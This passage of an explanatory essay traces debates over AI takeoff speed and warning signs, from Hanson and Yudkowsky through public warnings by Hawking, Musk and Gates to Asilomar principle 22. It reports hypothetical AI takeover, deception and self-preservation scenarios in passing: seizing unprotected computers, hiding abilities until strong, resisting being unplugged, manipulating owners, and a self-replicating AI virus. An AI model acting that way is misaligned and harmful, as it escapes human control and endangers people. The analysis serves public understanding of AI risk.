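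Yudkowsky also thought that AIs with different designs would find it hard to share what they had learned. Two AIs might each form a concept of the same apple, but they would store their thoughts in what amounted to different languages. In 2008, AI programmers could obtain standard data, but they did not buy ready-made knowledge to plug into a new system. He took this as evidence that an AI's improvements would stay with the AI that made them. A growing trade in such knowledge would have been evidence against his view, and anyone could have observed it.

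### Hanson's factors

Hanson started with the example of firms competing to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone, and asked how much better the best product would be than the second best or the average. A competitor who expects a large gap has more reason to fear that this round of competition will be the last. He listed 15 factors that affect the gap.

The most important factor for AI is "lumpy design", where a few crucial choices decide the result. Early wins that build on one another also widen the gap between the leader and its rivals, as does a valuable resource that is easy to seize and defend. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that takes over the internet's poorly protected computers and then keeps other AIs out.

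Leaks, shared standards and trade among rivals narrow the gap between them, and firms that own shares in their rivals have less to lose if a rival wins. With more competitors, the best is likely to be further above the average but closer to the second best, so one could infer little from the number of AI companies alone.

Outsiders can check many of these factors, such as whether companies publish their methods, use the same software, and hire one another's staff. A move towards secrecy could be visible years before a takeoff. It would show that one project had a better chance of getting far ahead, but not that a takeoff was near.

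Yudkowsky's more basic objection was that it is much easier to show that AIs will not leave one another behind than to show that together they will not leave people behind. Hanson replied that AIs would need laws and institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and would not want to endanger these by attacking people. Even if he was right, his factors measure the risk that a single project will dominate, so they would not reveal a danger from many AIs at once.

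### Architecture, content and early tests

Hanson expected AI developers to share more as the technology matured. New technologies usually appear in many forms and then converge on a few, which is why steam cars and pneumatic tube mail now look odd. He thought developers who kept to unusual standards would probably lose to groups that could build on one another's work.

Hanson divided an AI system into architecture, its most important and least modular features, and content, its many small, modular ones. If AIs improve mostly by gaining content, and developers share that content, the whole industry may grow very quickly without one project getting far ahead. If architecture matters more, a team with a series of powerful insights might get far ahead. Hanson calculated that 20 insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would make it about a million times as effective. He thought this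 was still far too little to take over the world, which he guessed would require more than 60 doublings.

Yudkowsky's estimate for the first stage was much lower. He suggested an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude between the critical point and advanced nanotechnology, with more afterwards. That is about 7 to 20 doublings, which Hanson's 20 insights would cover. They may have been measuring different things, since Hanson was thinking of something like economic output. But if Yudkowsky was right, a short run of major insights in one laboratory would be a serious warning, whereas Hanson would want to see many more.

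Hanson also expected developers to test their AIs for harmful behaviour as they approached human level, and to slow down if the results worried them. He suggested requiring developers to show, perhaps through insurance, that they could pay for plausible damage. Yudkowsky did not think testing could solve the problem, because an AI would face very different conditions once it was more powerful. Hanson asked why tests near human level should reveal nothing about an AI's later values. They disagreed about what people could conclude if an AI passed, but both would have reason to stop one that failed, so a failure would be a usable warning if the developers acted on it.

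### One project against the rest of the world

*Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, proposed another marker called crossover, the point after which most of a system's improvement comes from its own work rather than its makers'. Hanson responded on his blog that he still found it implausible for one project to go, within weeks, from losing to a single person with ordinary tools to taking over the world.

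Hanson argued that a hard takeoff would require one project to innovate faster than everyone else combined. The rest of the world is already trying to write better software, and any feedback that helps the project may help its rivals almost as much. Secrecy keeps rivals from copying the project's discoveries, but it also forgoes the income from selling them. Hanson compared the idea to that of someone in the year 1000 who has heard that industry is coming and imagines a blacksmith forging it alone, then waving it about in the town square.

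Crossover depends on how much of the work of improving a system is done by the system itself, while Hanson compares a project's rate of improvement with the rest of the world's. A system could pass crossover and still improve more slowly than its competitors, in which case it would not take over. A project that improved faster than the rest of the world would be dangerous by Hanson's reasoning, even if people still did much of the work. Outsiders cannot easily measure either sign in a secret project, and by the time its lead became obvious, there might be little they could do.

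### The argument over AlphaGo Zero

In 2017 Google's AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Yudkowsky's post *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), explains that the program used no human games and no hand-designed features of the game. It played against itself, passed the best human players after three days, and became the strongest version of AlphaGo up to then.

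Yudkowsky counted the Go program as evidence for his side. It had surpassed human players without using the knowledge of Go they had built up over many generations. A single laboratory had also pulled far ahead with a fairly simple system, which MIRI said was not supposed to happen if AI needed many components from a market of developers. Yudkowsky also pointed to how quickly the program had improved.

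Hanson replied that one capable system built around one simple tool offers little evidence about how complex a broadly capable system must be. He said people should look instead at systems that are strong in many fields, and that the human brain was arguably the only one available. In his reply to a similar claim about an earlier advance in Go, he had accepted that a small team working in secret can sometimes make a large advance in one product, but said that most progress comes from many small advances.

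AlphaGo Zero counts against a strong version of Hanson's view, in which a lone team can't get far ahead even in a narrow field, but it is much weaker evidence for a foom. Like Samuel's draughts program, it used a learning method designed by people to get better at a game, and it did not get better at designing AI. Yudkowsky acknowledged in the same post that most of his 2008 argument had been about self-improvement. AlphaGo Zero also shows the problem with speed as a sign, because the public heard about the three days of training only after they were over.

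### No fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (October 2017), Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm both tells people about a fire and makes it socially acceptable to leave. People who see smoke may stay in their seats because nobody else is moving and they don't want to look foolish. An alarm removes that fear because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

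He did not expect any event to do the same for general AI. Experts would continue to disagree about how close it was, and after each new achievement someone could still say that the hard part was yet to come. People who planned to wait for an unmistakable sign would probably wait too long.

This claim is about whether people will agree, so it could be true even if there were plenty of evidence. It is also a reason for governments or companies to agree in advance on what to measure, what level should raise an alarm, and how to respond. Yudkowsky himself had proposed something similar in 2001, a counter that would stop an AI after a fixed number of improvements. Choosing the right number would still be difficult, given his uncertainty about where a takeoff begins.

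### What would change Hanson's mind

Hanson was more confident that warnings would come in time. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, he said he was mostly sceptical that people would have to solve large problems before seeing any concrete sign of them. He thought human-level AI was at least a century away. He also worried that repeated early alarms would make the public less likely to listen when the danger was real.

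But he accepted that waiting would be a mistake if AI arrived in one great leap. If such a leap were equally likely in any year, and people expected it in about 200 years on average, the chance of it happening next year would be 0.5 per cent, which he considered high enough to justify early work.

The evidence most likely to change Hanson's mind was an innovation that greatly improved a system's performance. An architecture that made a system 10 or 100 times better could let one team suddenly leave the others behind, while a 10 per cent improvement would be worth having but wouldn't affect the larger argument. Hanson suggested testing this by building systems with different architectures, varying the amount of work that went into their content, and comparing the results. Evidence of an important architectural difference between human brains and those of other primates would also influence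 him.

He agreed that AlphaGo was a lump but thought it was in line with the lumps of the previous 70 years. He recalled an analysis that found AlphaGo's progress unusual for its date but normal for the computing power it used. If that analysis was right, a trend plotted against computing power might have predicted the progress. Such a trend would be a useful warning only if outsiders knew how much computing power a company was about to use.

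Hanson had also studied ratings, from one to five, of how automated about 800 kinds of job in the United States were. Twenty-five mostly ordinary job characteristics predicted about half of the variation in the ratings, and this pattern had hardly changed in 20 years. A break in the pattern might show that AI had begun to affect work in a new way. He admitted that such data would track AI's actual effects and not its most extreme possibilities. He did not think it was time to prepare for advanced AI, but said it might be time to set up a system to warn people when that time came.

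### A sign in the world economy

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued for gradual change in 2018. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports his prediction that world output will double over four years before it first doubles in a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing a little under 3 per cent a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, so people would notice the change well before the four years were up. Christiano reasoned that AI would be mediocre at improving itself before it excelled at it. He still gave a fast takeoff a chance of about one in three.

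Yudkowsky doubted that the economy would give this warning. Regulations might keep useful AI systems off the market, and he thought AI might destroy the world before ordinary people could buy a self-driving car. A deceptive AI might also hide its abilities until it was strong enough to act. In either case, growth would look normal while the danger increased. Christiano's sign is public and precise, but people who rely on it assume the takeoff will be gradual.

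Of the signs in the table, failed safety tests and large gains from architecture are the closest to usable warnings. Both could appear while people can still stop, if developers look for them and report what they find. The last two columns are inferences from the three men's arguments, not answers they gave.

| Sign | Author | Can outsiders observe it? | Before or after the danger begins? |
|---|---|---|---|
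| An AI can rewrite the standard AI textbook | Yudkowsky | Only if the project lets them test it | Probably after |
| A more primitive AI's improvements start to cascade | Yudkowsky | Probably not, though the project's staff might | As it begins |
| An AI reaches the level of a very clever person and stops | Yudkowsky, as evidence against his view | Yes, if the project releases it | People could confirm it only after taking the risk |
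| AIs of different designs trade skills and improve together | Yudkowsky, as evidence against his view | Yes | Before, but it concerns only the risk from a single AI |
| Leaks and shared standards become rarer, and early wins build on one another | Hanson | Largely | Before, but with no indication of when |
| An AI fails a test for harmful behaviour | Hanson | Only if developers report it | Before, if developers test early enough |
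| A new architecture makes a system 10 or 100 times better | Hanson | Yes, if developers publish it | Before, though perhaps only just |
| One project improves faster than the rest of the world | Hanson | Only in part | After |
| The pattern of job automation changes | Hanson | Yes | Before a gradual takeoff, but perhaps not before a sudden one |
| World output doubles within four years | Christiano | Yes | Before a gradual takeoff, but not before a sudden one |

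## Public warnings by scientists and technologists, 2014 to 2017

Yudkowsky and Hanson had debated mostly on blogs, but in 2014 Stephen Hawking warned newspaper readers about the danger of AI. Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, and Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, soon gave their own warnings. Reporters tended to treat these remarks as one warning, but only some of the speakers cited AI's ability to redesign itself as a reason for concern.

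| Date | Speaker and place | Words | Was self-redesign the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2014 | Hawking and three co-authors, *The Independent* | "An explosive transition is possible" | One reason among several |
| 3 August 2014 | Musk, Twitter | "Potentially more dangerous than nukes." | No |
| 8 October 2014 | Musk, *Vanity Fair* summit, San Francisco | "Particularly if [the machine is] involved in recursive self-improvement" | In part, as something that would increase the danger |
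| 24 October 2014 | Musk, Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon." | No |
| 2 December 2014 | Hawking, BBC interview | "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." | Yes, as he went on to explain |
| January 2015 | Open letter from the Future of Life Institute | "our AI systems must do what we want them to do" | No, though an attached document discussed it |
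| 28 January 2015 | Gates, Reddit | "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence." | No |
| March 2015 | Musk, StarTalk radio | "Then that's all she wrote." | Yes, as a condition |
| 29 March 2015 | Musk, Boao Forum, China | "Releasing the energy is easy; containing that energy safely is very difficult." | No |
| 8 October 2015 | Hawking, Reddit | "where an AI becomes better than humans at AI design" | Yes |

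### Hawking's three statements

Hawking wrote the 2014 article in *The Independent*, titled *Stephen Hawking*, with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and the MIT physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) told readers that it would be a mistake to dismiss intelligent machines as science fiction. An earlier version of the article, *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014), came out in April, when the film *Transcendence* opened in cinemas.

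In a 2014 article, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek listed autonomous weapons as a near-term worry and economic upheaval as a medium-term one. Further ahead, they saw no physical law that would prevent matter from computing better than a human brain does. This supports the possibility of machines with superhuman intelligence but does not show how fast they would improve. The four credited Good with the idea that such machines could repeatedly improve their own design, but they were more cautious than he was about the speed. Good had written that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, while they called an explosive transition "possible". They also feared machines that could outsmart financial markets and manipulate leaders, which a machine might do without redesigning itself. They asked for more research into the risks and did not propose a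 halt.

*The Independent* put Hawking's name in the headline. Haggstrom (2014), writing in Swedish, guessed from the style that Tegmark had written most of the article. The choice of name affected how people judged the warning. Ford (2018), in *Architects of Intelligence*, complained that none of the very prominent public figures who had spoken out was an AI expert. That is true of Hawking, Musk and Gates, but Russell co-wrote the textbook that Yudkowsky had used as his test for a self-improving AI.

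In December a BBC interviewer asked Hawking about his new communication software, which used a basic form of AI to suggest his next word. According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he feared the creation of something that could match or surpass people. He said it would "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate", and that people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. RNZ's *AI could be a 'threat to mankind'* (2014) gives a fuller version of the quotation, in which the redesign begins once humans develop artificial intelligence.

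Hawking gave no reason why a machine that only matched people would redesign itself faster and faster. His comparison with biological evolution also leaves out the ways people improve without changing their genes, such as science, better tools and working together. Hanson had argued that a self-improving project would have to outpace all of these. The BBC also quoted Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who expected full AI within a few decades but thought people would stay in charge of the technology for "a decently long time".

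Hawking was more specific in 2015, when a Reddit user asked how smart people could make AI without it surpassing them. In his answer, reprinted in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015), Hawking said the threshold would come when an AI became better than people at designing AI and could therefore improve itself without their help. People might then face an intelligence explosion, ending with machines further above us in intelligence than we are above snails.

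Hawking's condition fits Good's argument better than Good's own definition, because it requires a machine to surpass people only at designing AI. It also comes close to defining when people should raise an alarm. But designing AI involves many tasks, from writing code to choosing which experiments to run, and a machine might surpass people at some of them years before others. Hawking did not specify which tasks counted, or what people should do when a machine met the condition.

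### Musk and Gates

Musk's first warnings of 2014 came in two tweets, which Pasick (2014) reproduced in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*. Musk recommended Bostrom's new book *Superintelligence* and hoped that humanity was not just a "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main software. The comparison suggests that people will start something that continues without them, but the tweets don't explain how this would happen.

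Musk did mention recursive self-improvement at the *Vanity Fair* event in October. *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you* (Geier, 2014) reported Musk's example of a self-improving program that is assigned to remove spam and concludes that the best method is to remove the people who send it. The harm in this example comes from the program's goal, and self-improvement gives the program the power to carry it out.

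The most famous remark came two weeks later at MIT, after someone in the audience asked Musk whether he planned to enter the field of AI. In the transcript in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'*, he called AI probably the biggest existential threat and suggested national or international regulation. He then described a man with a pentagram and holy water who is sure he can control the demon he summons. The story is about overconfidence in controlling something that is already powerful when it arrives, and Musk's answer did not discuss machines that improve themselves.

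Musk focused on self-improvement in an interview with the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, which StarTalk's *Sunday* (2015) announced in March. In the transcript in StarTalk's *The Future of Humanity with Elon Musk*, he imagines a digital superintelligence capable of "rapid recursive self improvement in a non-logarithmic way". He says it would reprogram itself around the clock on millions of computers, and that people would be like a pet Labrador to it "if we're lucky".

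Hanson and Yudkowsky's dispute had been mostly about whether growth in ability would be "non-logarithmic". On a logarithmic curve, ability keeps rising, but each equal gain takes longer than the one before. Musk assumed, without argument, that this would not happen. Bill Nye, a science presenter and guest on the programme, asked what would happen if people unplugged the machine. Tyson replied that it might not let them. Nye still thought the problem solvable, because people have to keep the power stations running. Good had considered the same remedy in 1970, and his answer was more troubling than Tyson's, because the machine he imagined first persuaded its owners to give it reliable operators.

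Bill Gates gave different reasons for concern when a Reddit user asked him how great an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. Quartz reprinted his reply in *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*. He expected that machines would at first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which would be good if people managed it well. A few decades later, he expected, their intelligence would be strong enough to worry about. He said he agreed with Musk and could not understand why some people were unconcerned.

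Two months later, on 29 March, Gates and Musk appeared together at the Boao Forum, a business and political conference on the Chinese island of Hainan (Liu, *Tech tycoons' take on innovation in BFA*, 2015). In an interview there, Gates argued that the human brain runs a powerful learning algorithm on very slow hardware, so a computer running an equally good algorithm would pass human level almost at once (33rd Square, *Bill Gates and Elon Musk Discuss Superintelligence and More*, 2015). His argument implies a sudden jump, but the jump would come from the computer's speed and wouldn't require the machine to redesign anything.

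CSER's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artifical Intelligence* (2015) quotes Musk comparing AI with nuclear research. He wanted far more effort to go into AI safety than into advancing AI. Yudkowsky had used nuclear physics to explain how one improvement can lead to more than one further improvement, but Musk's point was about containment and would apply just as well to a machine that never changed.

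### The vocabulary of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom published his book in the summer of 2014, after Hawking and his co-authors had written about an intelligence explosion. Some of its terms came from others, but he brought them together in one argument that people outside the field could find. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. This definition describes what a mind can do, not how it came about, so Gates could worry about superintelligence without mentioning self-improvement.

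Bostrom treated the speed of takeoff as a separate question and expressed the rate of improvement as a fraction:

*rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance*

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. The rate of improvement is the first divided by the second, so it stays the same if both double. A system that helps improve itself adds more effort as it becomes more able, but progress accelerates only if the effort grows faster than the recalcitrance. Both sides of the 2008 debate can use this fraction to argue about the same quantities, but it does not settle the debate, since Hanson could say that recalcitrance would rise quickly.

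Bostrom also argued in the book that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a more intelligent machine might not be a kinder one. He built on Omohundro's argument that machines with very different goals would pursue some of the same things, such as survival and resources. Hawking used both ideas on Reddit in 2015. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he wrote, and he compared humanity to ants on land that an engineer is about to flood for a hydroelectric scheme.

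In his StarTalk interview, Musk also raised an idea from Bostrom's book, that a machine may carry out a goal in a way its makers would hate. He imagined an AI that has to maximise human happiness and injects people with dopamine and serotonin. In Bostrom's version, the AI implants electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres.

### The open letter and its research priorities

The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, released its open letter in January 2015. Hawking and Musk signed it, and Fortune (2015) later described it as a call for caution. The letter recommended more research into making AI systems robust and beneficial, and didn't mention self-improvement. Musk also gave $10 million for such research, as Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) noted.

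The signatories referred readers to a longer document, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, by Russell, Daniel Dewey and Tegmark. Much of it concerns nearer-term problems, including unemployment, legal liability for self-driving cars and security against hackers, but self-improving systems come up in two places.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence," published in 2015 by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, discusses verification, which means proving that a program meets its specification. If a program rewrites itself, the old proof no longer covers the new version, and the program may rewrite itself many times. Having each version verify the next is difficult because, as Gödel showed, a consistent formal system of sufficient power cannot prove its own consistency. A program therefore can't, in any straightforward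 way, establish that a successor reasoning by the same rules is trustworthy. The paper presents this as an open research problem.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", the document supporting the 2015 open letter on AI, also recommended research into whether an intelligence explosion was possible. To support this, it quoted a panel that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society, had convened in 2008 and 2009. The panel's members were sceptical overall about an explosion, but some wanted researchers to define the term better and work out how likely the different versions were. The letter did not declare that self-improving AI was on its way, and the supporting document left that question open.

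### From an argument to a headline

Musk's remark about spam contained three conditions: the machine would have to be superintelligent, it would be especially dangerous if it was improving itself recursively, and its goal would have to be harmful to people. If, purely for illustration, each condition had an even chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be one in eight.

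Geier's article quoted two of the conditions, but *Fortune*'s headline left both out. The *International Business Times* headline about Musk was "Artificial Intelligence Could Delete Humans Like Spam Email". Both headlines gave the absurd result without the chain of events that was supposed to produce it, which made Musk's warning look sillier than it was.

Reporters also changed the meaning of the remark when they shortened it. In Geier's version, the phrase about self-improvement follows a sentence about how fast AI is advancing and seems to qualify it. Shortlist's *Real life Tony Stark fears AI could 'delete' humans* shows that between the two, the interviewer, Walter Isaacson, asked why this was dangerous. Musk was giving a condition for danger, which the shorter version turns into a comment on the pace of research.

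Kedmey (2014) wrote in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* that Musk had spoken at MIT about a technology that could quickly spin out of its inventors' control. Musk's answer was about losing control, but he did not mention speed. Someone who already knew the argument for a fast takeoff could easily read it into the story about the demon.

Motherboard printed Musk's StarTalk remark with its long "if" clause intact, under a headline about superintelligent robots that might enslave people as pets. Griffin (2015) covered Hawking's Reddit answers under a more misleading headline, which said AI could wipe out humanity "when it gets too clever as humans will be like ants". Hawking had used the ants to explain what happens if a machine's goals conflict with human ones, but the headline presented intelligence itself as the danger. In the same answer, Hawking had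 agreed with a teacher of AI that the media often misrepresent what people say.

The Week left Bill Gates's moderation out of its headline, which was that artificial intelligence "is a threat to humans". A week before his Reddit session, in an interview that LessWrong users discussed under the title *Bill Gates*, he had called the problem worthy of study and said he did not want to stop or slow AI because of it.

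Bostrom (2015), in *A Difficult Topic*, complained of a general tendency to "assimilate any complex new idea to a familiar cliché" and wondered why people kept bringing up films and novels. The four scientists had themselves used a Hollywood film to interest readers in the subject, so part of the problem came from the audience they wanted to reach. Some critics were more careful than the headline writers. Idle Words' *Superintelligence*, a talk that mocks the whole idea, begins by setting out the premises that Bostrom's argument needs.

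### Worrying about Mars

Many AI researchers disliked the publicity. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* found no indication that superintelligence was a tangible threat, or even a serious research priority. The Week reported that Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, who had set up the 2008 panel as president of the AAAI, did not believe AI presented great risks.

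Stephen Wolfram, who created the software Mathematica, doubted the idea on theoretical grounds. In a February 2016 Reddit answer, reprinted in *Stephen Wolfram Q&A* (Wolfram, 2016), he argued that many things have much the same kind of intelligence, which makes "superintelligence" less plausible. But two systems that can compute the same things in principle may still differ a million-fold in speed, and a machine would not need a new kind of intelligence to outpace its makers.

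The best-known objection came in March 2015 from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu. He said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. People had not yet landed there, and he considered both problems too remote to work on usefully. He also thought talk of evil machines distracted from the more pressing question of jobs.

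*Superintelligence FAQ* replies to the comparison with overpopulation on Mars that leading AI scientists in one survey expected human-level AI as early as 2040 on average, and that progress might become very fast around that point. The second point is stronger, because a Mars colony would fill up over generations and its inhabitants could track its growth, while a fast takeoff would allow no such gradual warning. Russell later compared the situation to humanity preparing to move to Mars when nobody has considered what people will breathe there.

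Ng's objection was mainly about when to start work, which depends on how long the work will take. Hawking thought that making AI beneficial might take decades, and he wanted research to begin at once "rather than the night before the first strong AI is switched on". If he was right, a problem thirty years away could already be urgent. But early research may be wasted if nobody knows what the machines will be like, and Hawking did not answer that part of the objection.

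### Etzioni's survey

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried to find out what experts believed. In March 2016 the AAAI sent an anonymous question on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, an honour it gives to researchers with distinguished records. The question quoted a definition of superintelligence by Bostrom and asked when they thought people would achieve it. Eighty Fellows replied, or 41 per cent:

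- **Within 10 years:** none
- **In 10 to 25 years:** 6 people, or 7.5 per cent
- **In more than 25 years:** 54 people, or 67.5 per cent
- **Never:** 20 people, or 25 per cent

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* in September under the title *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity*. He added the last two groups together and concluded that 92.5 per cent of respondents thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. He also criticised an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, which he thought relied too much on people who attended specialised conferences.

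Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in the same magazine in November with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, but not whether it would be dangerous. A Fellow who expected it in 30 years and thought it very dangerous would have counted towards the 92.5 per cent. Müller and Bostrom had asked about the consequences, and more than half of their respondents gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity.

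Dafoe and Russell were right that the survey does not support the title. Three-quarters of the respondents expected superintelligence to arrive eventually. The survey is still reasonable evidence that few leading researchers in 2016 thought it was close, although more than half of the Fellows did not reply. It had no question about self-improvement, so respondents who chose "more than 25 years" could have expected either a sudden intelligence explosion or gradual progress.

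### Chollet against the explosion

François Chollet, a Google researcher and the creator of the machine-learning library Keras, disputed the mechanism of an intelligence explosion. In *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (November 2017), he objected that Good had treated intelligence as a property of a brain alone, apart from its body, surroundings and culture. Yudkowsky responded in December with *A Reply to Francois Chollet on Intelligence Explosion*.

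Chollet denied that any intelligence is general. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems, and argued that the human brain is specialised in the problems of being human. Yudkowsky replied that the theorem gives equal weight to every conceivable world, including worlds of pure noise, while real minds need to cope only with the orderly world they live in. In that world, some minds are capable of a much wider range of tasks than others, as humans are compared with chimpanzees. Yudkowsky has the stronger argument, because a machine could surpass people at every real task without violating the theorem.

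Chollet also argued that surroundings limit what a mind can achieve. Most people with exceptionally high IQs accomplish nothing exceptional, and a scientist depends on books, instruments and colleagues. He concluded that a better brain alone would gain little. Yudkowsky accepted that people need a culture to become scientists but denied that this makes the brain unimportant, since no upbringing turns a chimpanzee into a scientist. His earlier example, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed human players without studying their games. This also counts against Chollet, but only for a game that a computer can simulate perfectly. The limits Chollet described would still apply to a machine that has to run experiments in the physical world.

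Chollet observed that none of the billions of people who have lived has designed an intelligence greater than their own. He thought that only civilisation as a whole could do so, over a long time. This is a good reason to doubt that a machine of ordinary human ability would start an intelligence explosion by itself, but a weaker one if people can run thousands of copies of the machine as a research community, much as Hall had suggested in 2007.

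Chollet's last argument was that recursively self-improving systems already exist and do not explode. He gave the example of science, which produces tools and knowledge that help scientists do more science. He judged that scientific progress had been roughly steady even though the number of researchers and the money they spent had grown exponentially. He argued that each discovery makes the next one harder and that larger groups find it harder to coordinate. Yudkowsky replied, much as he had to Hanson, that having more scientists is not the same as having more intelligent ones.

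Chollet's history of science is evidence about how fast further improvement gets harder, a difficulty Bostrom calls recalcitrance. But nobody in 2017 could measure how fast a self-improving machine's research ability would grow.

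## The Asilomar principle on recursive self-improvement, 2017

In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute gathered about 155 people at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Musk and Schmidhuber attended, as did Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who had both publicly played down the danger. The meeting produced 23 principles for the development of AI. Number 22 gives developers a rule for recursive self-improvement, whose effects Good, Vinge and Hawking had predicted.

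### How the organisers reached 23 principles

The event began with a two-day workshop for researchers with grants from the institute. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists a workshop panel on whether recursive self-improvement would lead to a fast takeoff, a slow one or none. Specialists still treated this as an open question eight years after Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate.

The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the principles were drafted. The organisers gathered proposals from existing reports on AI and condensed them into a list. They surveyed the guests before the meeting and revised the list heavily. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the list, added principles and sometimes wrote several competing versions of the same one. The organisers then surveyed all the participants on every version and kept 23 principles, each supported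 by at least 90 per cent of participants. If everybody on the attendance list answered, about 16 objections were enough to exclude a principle.

This procedure favours wording that few people object to. Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), a guest's account of the meeting, calls most of the principles "generic platitudes". It reports that some people rolled their eyes at the lunchtime debate over wording, while people at other tables nearly came to blows.

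People who accepted the same principle could also disagree about the danger. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the principles and accepted the one that warns against assuming upper limits on AI. But he told the institute that this principle bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was close, and he worried much more about lost jobs.

When the Future of Life Institute published the list, GeekWire counted more than 800 supporters, including Musk, Hawking and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Inverse later put the number at 892 AI and robotics researchers and 1,445 others. The institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) also claimed the support of research leaders at Google Brain, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI.

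### The wording of principle 22

Principle 22 of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could lead to "rapidly increasing quality or quantity". It uses the word "must", which is unusually firm for this list, where most of the principles use "should".

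The phrase "designed to" makes the builders' purpose the test of whether the principle applies. The principle would cover Yudkowsky's seed AI, however weak it was at first, and Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. It would not cover Vinge's imaginary researchers, who accidentally create a superhuman mind while adjusting a program, or a company whose system turned out to be good at improving AI although its engineers had built it for something else. The danger comes from what a system can do, so a test of purpose misses accidents. Builders could also easily defend themselves by saying they had another purpose in mind.

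The phrase "recursively self-improve or self-replicate" joins two processes that most earlier writers on intelligence explosions had treated separately. A system replicates by copying itself, and the copies need not be better than the original. Either process is enough to bring a system under the principle. But the principle does not apply if a company starts ten thousand copies of its own AI model, because the company is doing the copying, even though the quantity rises just as fast. The word "self" also makes it unclear whether the principle covers a model that helps to train its replacement, since that model does not change its own code.

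"Rapidly increasing quality or quantity" presumably excludes harmless cases, such as the compiler that speeds itself up a few times and then stops improving, but the phrase has no unit of measurement. Hanson had imagined an economy that doubles every month, and Yudkowsky had allowed for a takeoff lasting two years. Both are rapid by ordinary standards, but they would leave very different amounts of time to react. "Quality" might mean speed, test scores or skill at designing AI. The word "could" widens the scope again, because even a small chance of rapid growth seems to be enough. On a strict reading, the principle might have covered even Eurisko.

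"Strict safety and control measures" might mean a colleague who reviews every change, a computer with no internet connection, or a counter like the one Yudkowsky proposed in 2001. The principle does not forbid building a self-improving system, but builders could also disagree about whether the measures have to be in place before it first runs.

### Three systems to test it on

The table applies the wording to a coding assistant that an AI laboratory uses in its own work, to a program that copies itself with the help of an AI model, and to an automated search that tests neural network designs and keeps the best.

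| Phrase | Coding assistant | Self-copying program | Search for network designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Designed to" | No, if its makers meant it for general programming | Yes | Yes, but to improve other networks |
| "Recursively self-improve or self-replicate" | Only if its successor counts as the same system | Yes, it replicates | Only if the networks it finds help to run the next search |
| "Rapidly increasing quality or quantity" | Possibly quality | Quantity | Possibly quality, though training each candidate takes time |
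| Does principle 22 apply? | Doubtful | Yes | Probably not |

The principle is easiest to apply to self-copying programs. Clark reports in *Import AI 467* that university researchers have built a prototype virus that uses AI models to break into computers and then runs on their processors. Unlike an ordinary computer virus, this one is an AI system, and because it copies itself, it falls under the principle even if its abilities never improve.

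The coding assistant is a much harder case. Suppose a laboratory's staff use it to write the code that trains the next version. The next version is a better assistant, so they write the code for the one after that more quickly. This is a loop of the kind Good described, with people still in it, but nobody designed the assistant for that purpose. If the managers then decide that the assistant should take over the whole job, the principle arguably applies from that day on, although the software is the same and nobody outside the laboratory could tell the difference.

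### A rule without a number or an inspector

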